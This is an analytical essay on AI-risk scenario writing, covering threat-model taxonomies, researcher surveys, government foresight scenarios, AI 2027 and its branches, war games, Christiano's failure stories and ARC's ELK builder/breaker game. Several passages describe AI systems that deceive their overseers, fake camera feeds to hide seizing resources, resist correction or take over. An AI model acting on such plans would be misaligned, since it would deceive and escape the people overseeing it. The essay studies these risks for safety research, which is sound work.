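| Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff | Slow | One system | Varies | A strategic race | Not enough in the time |

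A writer who makes one part of the plot easier to believe has to make another part harder to believe. In the fast stories, the AI must seize power from a very weak position, so it has to be extraordinarily capable. In the slow stories, it already runs factories and drones, so it can be less capable, but the writer has to explain why everyone kept deploying it for years while things went wrong.

The danger may be greatest when quick fixes work long enough for people to hand over control and then stop working, as in Christiano's 2021 story. There is no disaster if the fixes always work, and if they never work, a series of accidents that people can't repair might frighten governments into stopping AI development. A writer who tries only these two extremes could find both fairly safe and miss the dangerous case.

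In 2022, the DeepMind group that proposed specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two technical faults also sorted other people's threat models by which of these faults caused the catastrophe and how it came about. The group considered two routes to catastrophe, a misaligned system seeking power and many systems that people depend on interacting in ways nobody can stop. Five of the models, including one of Christiano's, combined both faults with power-seeking. The group found no model in which goal misgeneralisation led to disaster through many interacting systems. That route may be unlikely, or nobody may have written about it yet. The group left out stories in which the main fault is how people choose to use AI.

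One critic applied a version of the variation test to the group's consensus model, in which the AI deliberately deceives its overseers. Even without deliberate deception, training on human approval still rewards answers that mislead people, which could be enough for a disaster. A member of the group replied that a detail belongs in a threat model if most of the probability of catastrophe involves it and it suggests something to do. This researcher guessed odds of 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception, and thought that getting hidden knowledge out of AI systems was a useful research target. The reply is a good one and shows a limit of the test, since a disaster may be possible without an assumption but much more likely with it.

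Later classifications are wider. DeepMind's Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, but concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment. Critch likens his Flash War to a structural risk, one that comes from the relationship between the parties, so it falls outside their main focus. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates sudden, "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller connected disruptions build up until they cross a critical threshold. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen and Goldstein, classifies the ways people might survive. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that such systems will destroy humanity. Any story of survival has to make one of the premises false, so readers can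 tell which one its author doubts.

### Which stories do researchers believe?

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in June 2021, reports the views of prominent AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. The organisers wrote to 135 people and 75 answered. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among six options: a single hostile superintelligence, each of the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other".

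The median answers were similar, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other", but individual answers varied much more. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and almost two thirds of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. The organisers measured the spread by the average distance from the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different answer, that distance would have been about 28 points, so the actual spread was roughly a third to two thirds of what total disagreement would have produced.

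The respondents also weren't confident in their answers. The median respondent rated their confidence 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die). Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario, though some may have done so only because they came to think another disaster would happen first.

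The survey asked researchers how a catastrophe would happen if there were one, so it doesn't measure how likely one is. It also predates Critch's and Christiano's 2021 stories. But the high figure for "other" suggests that the published stories left out much of what worried these researchers. Most of the alternatives they described in comments had no public write-up.

### Governments and think tanks vary everything at once

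Researchers on discussion sites usually change a story one assumption at a time, and choose which assumption by interest. Government foresight teams start from a list of uncertainties and combine them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, uses six:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies, countries and the public share access to it
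- how secure and controllable it is
- how much people use it
- how many workers it replaces
- how far countries cooperate

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. The five resulting narratives range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected, to Take-Off, in which AI systems with concealed goals control critical infrastructure.

Even with only two settings for each of the six uncertainties, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so five stories cover about 8% of them. With all five settings, there are 5⁶ = 15,625. For its first set, developed in 2023, the office had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Staff removed the ones that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

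The 2026 scenarios don't test assumptions well because several change at once. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability but differ on the other five scores. AI causes far more disruption in Open Frontier, but a reader can't tell how much of that comes from freely available models and how much from wider use. Misaligned systems with hidden goals appear in Take-Off, where AI is most capable and countries are racing, so a reader can't separate the effects of capability and racing either. The office concedes that it generally assumes more capable AI will be used more, though this need not be true.

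The office wants officials to use its scenarios to test whether a policy would hold up in all five worlds, so the worlds should differ in many ways at once. It gives no likelihoods, and it deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can add their own. The danger is that a policy that works in all five worlds will look safe in all 64 combinations.

The Centre for Future Generations, or CFG, a European think tank, did something similar in 2025 and published more of its working. Its staff listed 25 factors, cut them to nine, and gave each a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, or whether a binding international safety agreement exists. That makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG lists four kinds it dropped:

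- worlds with no reliable alignment method but also no automated AI research, because alignment matters less there
- worlds without a safety agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone while the American lead over China is under a year
- worlds with powerful freely available models and no large-scale misuse
- worlds with an arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research

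If each rule simply deletes its combinations, the rules leave 5 of the 8 combinations of automated research, alignment and the arms race, 7 of the 8 combinations of the two leads and the agreement, and 3 of the 4 combinations of open models and misuse. The ninth factor, whether AI agents are economically useful, can still go either way, so 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations remain. CFG's staff reduced these to about ten stories by grouping similar worlds and keeping those they thought most relevant to decisions. The published set has five groups, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff.

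The third rule, which drops harmless open models, needs the most care. CFG's staff say they adopted it because misuse matters more to policymakers and they wanted a manageable number of stories, not because they thought harmless open models were unlikely. The link between open models and misuse in the CFG scenarios therefore comes from the rule and isn't evidence that open models lead to misuse. CFG's method is also less independent of the informal stories than it looks. Its staff studied *What 2026 looks like* as an example to follow, and Kokotajlo was one of the 20 experts who commented on their drafts.

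### Branches off *AI 2027*

A scenario that branches allows a cleaner comparison than several separate scenarios, because its endings share every event up to the split. *AI 2027* splits in late 2027, when OpenBrain, the story's leading American AI company, has evidence that its best AI is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and AI takes over. In the other, it slows down and people stay in charge.

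The hopeful ending needs researchers to succeed at alignment within months, as well as the decision to slow down, and the team calls its technical assumptions there optimistic. If the researchers failed, a slower OpenBrain might simply reach the first ending later. A third version, in which the company slows down but the research fails, would show how much slowing down helps by itself.

Later branches change who ends up in control. In one from October 2025, the head of an AI company seizes power. A human being still decides what happens, but everybody else may be as powerless as they would be after an AI takeover. Solving alignment in Christiano's sense usually helps prevent disaster, but it would make this one easier, because a chief executive who wants to take over with AI needs systems that do what he wants.

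In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a branch about rival AIs. Critch made a similar change when he replaced one superpower with many. Some people find rivalry reassuring because AI systems that want different things might keep each other in check, much as Hanson expects courts and companies to do, but this would protect people only if at least one of the stronger rivals cared what happened to people or still needed something people had.

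## How do critics and exercises change a draft?

An author who changes an assumption also decides what follows from the change, and may make the same mistake in every version. Researchers therefore ask other people to criticize their drafts. They also ask people to act out the situation, to see what the people in the story might do if the author weren't choosing for them.

### Repeating until the critics stop

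Participants in AI Impacts' AI Vignettes Project write short, concrete histories of the future, called vignettes. A participant writes a draft, asks others to comment on its realism, revises it, and repeats "until realism critiques subside". AI Impacts hoped to check abstract views against concrete cases, develop better intuitions, and notice recurring themes. It also wanted to fill in the range of plausible futures, so that people's thinking would be less biased, and to keep a collection that others could use.

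The group ran two small workshops. Kokotajlo's notice for a two-day online session in June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, included sample criticisms. One critic asks "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" because somebody in the story fails to react. Another asks how and why twenty nations came to promise each other not to build a kind of AI, because the writer gave no cause for the event. Neither question requires much knowledge of AI. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views, and they could come only to criticise.

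Kokotajlo's plan is meant to end with participants understanding their own views better, whereas AI Impacts' loop ends when critics have no more objections. A writer can reach one of these points without the other. They may never satisfy a stubborn critic but still learn exactly why the two of them disagree, or they may satisfy every critic and learn only what the critics already believed.

The stopping rule works well if critics make different mistakes. Suppose each critic has a 10% chance of noticing a given flaw, independently of the others. The chance that n critics all miss it is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 12% for 20 critics and less than 0.003% for 100. But suppose also that one flaw in five rests on a belief that all the critics share, so none of them can see it. The chance that a flaw survives is now

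0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ

This is about 30% for 20 critics, and it never falls below 20% no matter how many more the writer asks. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real for stories shared among people who read the same sites and often know each other. When these critics have no more objections, the writer learns that they agree but still needs another reason to think they are right.

Criticism can also die down because the critics get bored or the writer has deleted whatever they objected to. If readers doubt a treaty between twenty nations, the writer can replace it with "some international coordination". The doubts will probably stop, but the story will be less specific.

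AI Impacts admitted that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. A theme may therefore recur in the collection because the same few people wrote the stories. CFG chose its critics more carefully and collected its outside experts' comments in structured sessions.

### The argument under Christiano's story

Christiano's 2021 story drew about forty comments, and he answered many of them at length. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, found the ending implausible because nothing in the story explains why a more likely disaster doesn't happen first. Several other readers had similar worries.

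One critic asked why Christiano's story contains war games but no war. The critic argued that wars have been common throughout history, and that rapid technological change makes it more likely that some side will gain an advantage, or think it has, and try something risky. The critic added that the seventy years without a major war might owe a lot to luck. Christiano did not dispute the point about luck, but replied that he had mostly extended the recent trend, that a war might come before the story begins, and that the takeoff would feel much shorter than seventy years.

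Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened for a while, gives a rough check on Christiano's reply. After 70 years without a major war, it puts the chance of one in the next m years at m / (71 + m), which is about 4% for the story's three-year takeoff and about 30% for a thirty-year one. The rule assumes that each year is as dangerous as the ones before, which the commenter doubted. Christiano's answer is reasonable for the version he wrote, but a version that lasts decades needs a better reason for leaving war out.

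The same commenter asked why the AI systems seem to be on one side. Christiano said they aren't, and that they fight all the time in dull ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. But he said many of them would do well in a world where people are deceived, because they all aim to make things look good and faked cameras can make everything look good at once. He had no strong view on whether they would explicitly coordinate. He said the story feels like "us vs them" partly because of what he assumed the systems learn, and that it would feel less so if their goals varied more.

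Another reader asked why no AI inspector earns a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano answered that the plan must not look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on new AI systems, designed by other AI, that people can judge only by predictions of their behavior.

Christiano then conceded that this was one of the big ways in which the story was more pessimistic than his default view, and that his assumptions might rule out the most plausible failures. He still expected events to become incomprehensible eventually. But given a takeoff of several years and a reasonably competent society, he thought it more likely that AI would first have time to solve alignment or help people move to a different world order. This concession matters to anyone using the story as a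 forecast. It matters less if the story is read as conditional, since Christiano had already called the setting unlikely, but it shows that the chosen assumptions make the ending less likely as well as more interesting.

Wei Dai's own candidate for an earlier disaster was AI-written propaganda. He asked what stops countries, political factions and individuals from using it to drive people collectively insane. Christiano answered that AI in the story is still aligned enough to protect people, and that most people never see hostile messages. When Wei Dai asked how this would work, Christiano said he had no short answer but described several defences. People would ignore strangers, AI would read messages first and warn about their intended effect, and senders would risk losing a deposit or being held legally liable. His main argument was that recognising that a message will mislead somebody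 takes about as much skill as writing it, so an equally capable defender can keep up.

Wei Dai then described a harder attack, in which someone's AI holds an ordinary-seeming conversation about ethics, perhaps for years, while steering the other person towards a chosen conclusion. Christiano had been thinking of attacks on people going about their daily business, and thought most moral argument could wait until the dangerous period was over, but he worked through the case. An attacker might draft several natural remarks and send only the most persuasive one. The defender doesn't see the discarded remarks, so it can't tell manipulation from chance until the errors keep pointing the same way. Christiano thought the defence wasn't especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilisation to manage, and he compared it to cybersecurity. Propaganda arguably deserves a story of its own.

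Wei Dai also asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI systems propose methods and criticise each other's proposals. Christiano said that they do, and that the systems in the story are the product of such methods or better ones. He wasn't sure that any of these methods would change the main course of events. Wei Dai suggested that the post explain what happened when the researchers tried this. The published story still doesn't explain it, although Christiano's notes at the end acknowledge the gap.

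One anonymous reader challenged the story's claim that people would lose track of the machinery. The reader argued that technology is already enormously complex, but somebody understands each layer, and there will always be reports on how well a mining robot performs for its cost. Christiano called this "the key question". Understanding based on reports about outcomes worries him, because people who use those reports to eliminate near misses may turn near misses into full catastrophes. Another commenter replied that a car is still a box with wheels and an engine, and that an AI would struggle to hide a machine gun in the steering wheel, especially if it had to buy parts from independent suppliers. That is a fair point about cars, but it has less force for the software and AI-designed sensors that the plot depends on.

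Critch asked Christiano which machines in the story were misaligned, and why. Christiano said all of them were, because each does things it can easily tell its operators wouldn't want. He added that no machine in the story tries to help people but fails because of how the machines interact. This reply distinguished the story from Critch's Production Web, where competition causes much of the harm, more clearly than the story itself had. Christiano also said he could fill a dozen pages with the training of one AI system and another dozen with the hopes of the people using it, so a writer has to choose which parts to spell out.

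In this case, the criticism did more to clarify the argument around the story than to change the story. Because the story was one of a series, an objection to it may affect the next one. Authors do sometimes revise the text, usually slightly. *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)*, which follows a company called MegaAI and its new virtual assistant, gained a few lines in one dialogue after a comment by Kokotajlo.

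### War games and the writing of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo thinks *What 2026 looks like* began as a couple of hours' writing at a workshop, after which he spent very roughly two months on it, half-time. He told jasmi.news that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, though later in the same interview he said it took a whole year. By these estimates, *AI 2027* took 30 to 60 times as much labour.

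For the first couple of months, the team was only Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. They started with the end of 2024 and worked forward. When the team reached what Kokotajlo calls the "really crazy parts" of 2027, they stopped writing and played war games, in which each participant plays someone such as a president or the head of an AI company and decides what that person does next. The team counts about 25 of these exercises and mentions hundreds of different participants in its credits. They considered publishing one game as the scenario, but decided to write their own and borrow ideas from the games.

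A game can help because a lone writer decides what every character does and can easily let a president overlook a move that would spoil the plot. A player who wants the president to succeed has a reason to look for that move.

Kokotajlo's favourite example is a lie detector. In one game, the American and Chinese leaders were negotiating a treaty, and neither side's advisers could say how they would check that the other was complying. Somebody proposed asking the new AI systems, which were somewhat better than humans at research and thought about fifty times as fast, to design a polygraph that really works. The team decided that this was probably possible. Both governments could then test their whole leadership every day, asking whether anybody, to the best of their knowledge, was violating the treaty or planning to. A state could cheat only by hiding the violation from its own chain of command.

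In the game, the lie detector also changed politics inside the United States. The president started testing people for loyalty, and many turned out to have been pretending, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until the game.

The game gave the team a series of consequences to examine, and readers can now question each one. For example, a government could set up a secret programme so that its leaders can truthfully say they know nothing about it, and daily questioning would miss it. The game also showed that a single invention might make a treaty easier to verify and a government easier to overthrow. A writer thinking only about treaties could have missed the risk of a coup. The game didn't show whether such a detector can be built.

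*AI 2027* went through several rounds of written comments. In the largest, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented on a draft, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. The team spent the next couple of months working through the comments and building the website while Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it flow. So the December commenters read a plainer text than the public did, and readers may be less inclined to question the same event when it is told well.

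The experts were less help with politics. The team asked people at Washington think tanks and congressional staff how things were shaping up, and Kokotajlo reports that "nobody knows". The scenario has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, but the team isn't confident that he will run. Kokotajlo thinks an earlier draft had California passing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. When the bill failed to become law, the team wrote the scenario without any meaningful regulation. Events prompted that change, but the team had no events to learn from for the parts set in 2027, so it had to rely on the games and the comments.

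### Role-play with fixed rules

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, compared ways of thinking about the future of AI and concluded that participatory methods, such as workshops and role-plays, were perhaps the most promising. Novelists and film-makers have to entertain, tend to put AI in a robot body, and rarely answer for what they get wrong. Experts who write alone produce careful arguments, but their predictions tend to be inaccurate, partly because each expert sees the subject from one discipline. Surveys show what people believe but not why. When people from different fields play out a situation together, they have to respond to one another's reasons. Avin added that such exercises must be realistic, combine different kinds of knowledge, and use data.

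That conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants play the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It was free-form when it began in 2018, and its designers gave it firmer rules in 2019. Fixed rules let organisers run the same exercise many times and look for patterns, while the *AI 2027* team played games mainly to find out what might come next in one story.

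The organisers of Intelligence Rising have reported on 43 games over four years, drawing on the facilitators' experience. They found that races between developers were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep robust. Theft of AI systems and other cybersecurity failures mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

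These findings describe how players behave under a designer's rules. If the rules reward the player who reaches advanced AI first, the players will race, and running the game 43 times will reproduce the race without adding evidence that one is likely in the real world. The players also aren't presidents, and they know that nobody will die if they gamble. The organisers' findings are most useful where the rules don't determine the result. A designer can build a race into a game fairly easily, but it is harder to build in the particular arguments that make an agreement fail, so those are worth collecting.

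### Does a critic owe a rival story?

Kokotajlo would like critics to write their own scenarios. Two people who have each written one, even a single page, can look for where their stories diverge. They may agree about the next three years, after which one expects an explosion of AI progress and the other expects gradual economic change. Because both have given dates, they also know when they will find out who was right. He suggested that critics could accept *AI 2027* up to the step they reject and write only what comes after.

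Some people on LessWrong object to the demand that critics write a whole scenario of their own. One wrote that this takes a lot of work when someone only wants to criticise one aspect of another person's scenario, and that most of the useful details won't come in the form of a story anyway. Even a small inconvenience puts critics off, and when the stakes are high, losing their criticism could do serious harm.

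A defender of Kokotajlo replied that detailed accounts of the near future are scarce, and that the person who has done the most to supply them has the best right to ask others for a much smaller effort. He compared the situation to a shared room that has needed painting for years, where one person finally paints most of it and people who never picked up a brush complain about the colour. Someone answered that if the decorator also brought in plants, a user of the room who was allergic to them could validly complain without having decorated anything. Another participant doubted that anybody could know the effect of such demands, since they might produce more stories or drive away people whose comments were useful.

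Whether a critic should offer a rival story depends on the objection. A critic who shows that one step doesn't follow from the previous one has found a mistake, and a rival story would add nothing. But calling a step unlikely means comparing it with alternatives. If *AI 2027* gives an event a 50% chance and the critic gives it 5%, the critic has put the other 45 points on other outcomes, and it is fair to ask which ones. The answer may take only a sentence, and a full scenario is needed only when the critic rejects the whole course of events, as someone does who thinks advanced AI will turn out fine.

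Kokotajlo especially wants to hear from those optimists, preferably people at AI companies. He asks for at least a tenth of the detail in *AI 2027*, including how developers will align their systems and who will decide what the systems value. He was somewhat disappointed with a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that described what would happen in 2025, 2026 and 2027 but gave much less detail about how to make AI safe and who would control it.

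The AI Futures Project held a contest for scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo considered very low quality. In one, life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. Kokotajlo marked both down for plausibility, though he didn't call either impossible. Other entries skipped long stretches of time or left important questions open. He thought much better of *The History of the Future* by Rudolf Laine, which goes period by period and covers politics, ordinary life, the technology and alignment.

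The small number of entries might mean that critics have no worked-out alternative, or that people with good alternatives don't have time outside their jobs to write a scenario. Kokotajlo says that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy to write about it. The judges had also just published their own scenario, so they may have found the entries that differed most from it less plausible than other readers would have.

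His group has found an easier way to get scenarios. Participants write for three hours, then read each other's work for an hour. At one session the organisers taped all the scenarios to a wall, from the fastest timeline to the slowest, so that people could walk along it and find someone they disagreed with.

At least one critic of *AI 2027* wrote a rival scenario. Kokotajlo thanked the writer for taking up the challenge and said the rival scenario started off somewhat plausibly but became implausible in early 2028. In another reader's summary of Kokotajlo's objections, developers would easily notice an openly misbehaving AI and train the behaviour away, while an AI only pretending to be aligned would have no reason to do anything obviously harmful until it could take over.

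## How are stories used to test a proposed solution?

Kokotajlo wants optimists to explain how developers will align their AI systems and who will control those systems. Each answer is a proposed solution that researchers can test with a story. Christiano tests a method of training AI by looking for a story in which it produces a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project tests a government policy by trying to write a story in which it works.

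### Propose, break, repeat

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a way to train AI that might be safe and trying to think of a plausible story in which it fails. If he finds such a story, he changes the method or tries another. He counts a method as a failure if the AI ends up "egregiously misaligned", meaning that it strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if the method costs too much to compete with ordinary training.

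Christiano's first example is an AI that sees the world through cameras. One model predicts what the cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan that they would rate highly. In the failure story, the prediction model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Under some plans, the AI gathers resources in ways the raters can't recognise, then feeds the cameras a fake scene. The fake can look better than any real future, so the AI chooses one of these plans. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He still rejected the method because the story was consistent with everything he knew about the world.

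He adds detail to a story to see whether it holds together. For example, the AI might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody recognises, and then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker.

Working out the details of a story sometimes shows that it is impossible. In a proposal called imitative generalisation, people search for a model of the world that they can understand and that also predicts events well. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, so that the best model would consist of facts about atoms and leave out facts about familiar objects. He then noticed that the computer running this simulation would have to simulate itself in full, which is impossible. But the story only requires the AI to use concepts that are alien to people, and these don't have to be atoms. With that change the story is possible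 again, and imitative generalisation still fails in it.

Christiano would count two outcomes as success. One is a precise method for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, and which people should then build and test. He put the chance of finding such a method at 25–50%. The other is a general story about why alignment might be impossible, drawn from all the particular failure stories.

### One round with a diamond

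*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this procedure into a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a case in which it fails.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its defences are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI uses a predictor to forecast the video that each sequence of actions would produce, then picks a sequence whose video people would approve of. But the video may look just as good if somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

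More cameras would help for a while, but the researchers don't want to rely on people staying ahead of an AI that searches for ways to fool them. They would rather ask the predictor, which has to take the fake into account to forecast the video correctly and so in some sense "knows" about it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report such facts honestly.

The builder starts with the obvious method of adding a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The builder trains the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can easily spot any tampering, and hopes it will also be honest in hard cases.

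The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different variables. A Bayes net is a network of variables whose links represent how each one affects the probability of others. The predictor's variables might represent what occupies each point in space, while a person's variable represents whether the diamond is in the vault.

The builder then describes the reporter they hope to get, called the direct translator. It finds the points the diamond occupies, checks whether they are inside the vault, and answers accordingly.

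The breaker describes another reporter that the same training could produce, the human simulator. It works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Write z for the predictor's internal state and v for the video and actions that a person can see. The direct translator computes T(z) and the human simulator computes H(v). In every easy case the person is right, so

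T(z) = H(v)

and both reporters get the same training score. In a hard case with a good fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

Mistakes by the people who label the training data make this worse. In an invented example, people answer 20 of 10,000 training questions wrongly. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels because it copies the mistakes. The direct translator matches only 9,980, so training favours the human simulator.

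The builder may now object that the breaker's case is implausible because no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that an AI might reason this way at least some of the time, and that a method that fails on a simple reasoner is unlikely to work on a messy one. The breaker therefore wins, and the builder must propose something else.

In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws, an observer who checks only three others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter does well in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

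When the builder uses AI assistants to teach people the missing physics, the breaker points out that explaining a discovery to people may take far more computing power than making it, so the method would be uncompetitive. Finally, the builder has people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best. The breaker replies that this net may have no variable for "diamond", so people who use it couldn't say whether the diamond is still there. ARC calls the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones ontology identification, and much of its work at the time concentrated on it.

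### Why the story only has to be possible

The breaker can win with a very unlikely story. The authors allow this because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, when there is little time to invent a replacement. They want a method that works however far developers scale AI up and whatever it learns.

Christiano also thinks this standard makes the research faster. It's easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it would usually behave, and researchers can use toy cases like the vault without waiting for experiments. He compares this to early cryptography, when people told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

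Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is convincing enough to make him abandon a method. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible. Another commenter noted that a loose standard of plausibility would rule out any method that could conceivably fail, while a strict one would reduce the test to judging what will probably happen. Christiano agreed that there is a spectrum and saw no need for a firm line, as long as the remaining failure stories become less plausible over time.

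One objection to this test is that it rejects methods that would work in practice. It rejects both a method that fails in 2% of the ways AI might turn out and one that fails in 60%, though the difference should matter a great deal to a company choosing between them. Christiano doesn't take a rejection as a prediction that the method will fail. He wrote in the comments that much of his disagreement with more pessimistic researchers comes from believing that "winging it" may work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only experiments would matter, and he wanted people to do both kinds of work at once.

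The worst-case test can reject techniques that could be useful, as experiments on ELK show. Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, an online reference page, cites results on "quirky" language models, which researchers deliberately train to give false answers in some contexts. By reading these models' internal activity, researchers recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful answers. That could be very useful to a developer, but the breaker would still reject the technique because, on questions too hard for people, it might recover only what a person would believe.

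### What became of the programme

ARC next opened the game to the public. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that handled every counterexample published so far. Entrants only had to force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample, not solve the problem. According to Longterm Wiki, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes, because a human simulator uses only what a person can see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among the explanations that fit the video. Its answers would vary with the internal state but reveal nothing about what the predictor knows.

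In December 2021 the authors expected to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Longterm Wiki's page, from early 2026, calls the problem fundamentally unsolved and says no proposal has survived the game. It counts three permanent researchers at ARC, so few people have worked on the problem full-time.

ARC continued to use the builder and breaker method. According to Longterm Wiki's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, its later agenda focuses on two main problems, ELK and "alignment robustness". The agenda has critics, including David Matolcsi, who published a post in May 2025 on obstacles to its work on estimating very low probabilities.

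The game was better at finding flaws in proposals than at producing one that worked. Its later rounds give a specific reason to doubt that more careful labelling would be enough, because labels made by people reward a system for predicting what people would say. Before the game, somebody could reasonably have hoped that careful labelling would suffice.

### Scenario scrutiny

A very simple story can't test a policy, because other governments and companies will react to it. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, proposes that a policy's advocate try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The team thinks many proposals will run into problems at some step.

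The simplest problem a story can reveal is that a proposal has no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI may try to write the scene and find that they don't know who would do what. A story can also show that a proposal rests on a bad analogy. Retraining programmes make sense if new machines create new jobs, but in a scenario where AI does all knowledge work, displaced office workers move into manual jobs only until AI researchers solve robotics.

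Many strategists want the United States to beat China to advanced AI. The team quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would then do with a lead of perhaps a year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or do nothing and enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Each choice leads to a very different story, and the proposal to win the race doesn't specify which one to make.

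Legal liability does badly as a solution in the scenario of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold and may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain must either continue and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and give up its lead. A law that makes AI companies pay for harm might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it barely affects this decision. An advocate of liability can reply that the main danger is criminals misusing AI, or that liability only has to solve part of the problem. The team accepts both replies. For partial solutions, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters and asking how far the author had to depart from their usual expectations to write it.

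The team also found a mistake in its own plan this way. While drafting what became *AI 2040*, its members wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. They then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance doesn't exist, so they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their actual policy priorities to match.

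The team looks for missed opportunities and ways to cheat by asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody could do better by acting differently. One reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy without changing anyone's interests. The team had already allowed for ignorance and failures to coordinate, but a writer who assumes that leaders are sensible will still leave out events like this.

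In the breaker's game, one failure story is enough to reject a method, because the method is meant to be safe however AI turns out. Scenario scrutiny tests political plans, and every policy fails in some possible world, such as one where an unrelated war starts. A failure story therefore counts against a policy only if it is reasonably likely.

A success story proves much less, because it shows only that somebody can describe a path to a good outcome. An advocate could write an excellent scenario for a policy that works in a future with a 4% chance of happening and does harm in the rest. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably reject a firm that doesn't have one, but shouldn't hire a firm just because it does.

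Getting stuck is therefore the informative result, but it isn't conclusive, because the policy may be hopeless or the writer may not have thought of the right next step. Christiano's game has the same weakness when the breaker gets stuck. Christiano didn't expect a proof of safety. He thought the best available evidence would be convincing arguments plus some years of trying and failing to find a failure story.

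### *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project applied the test to its own recommendations in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the authors' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the story, companies would have reached superintelligence in 2030, but the two governments delay it by ten years.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are:

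- **2029:** The United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
- **Early 2030s:** Existing companies train more capable AI under a limit that both countries raise together. All AI research is public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
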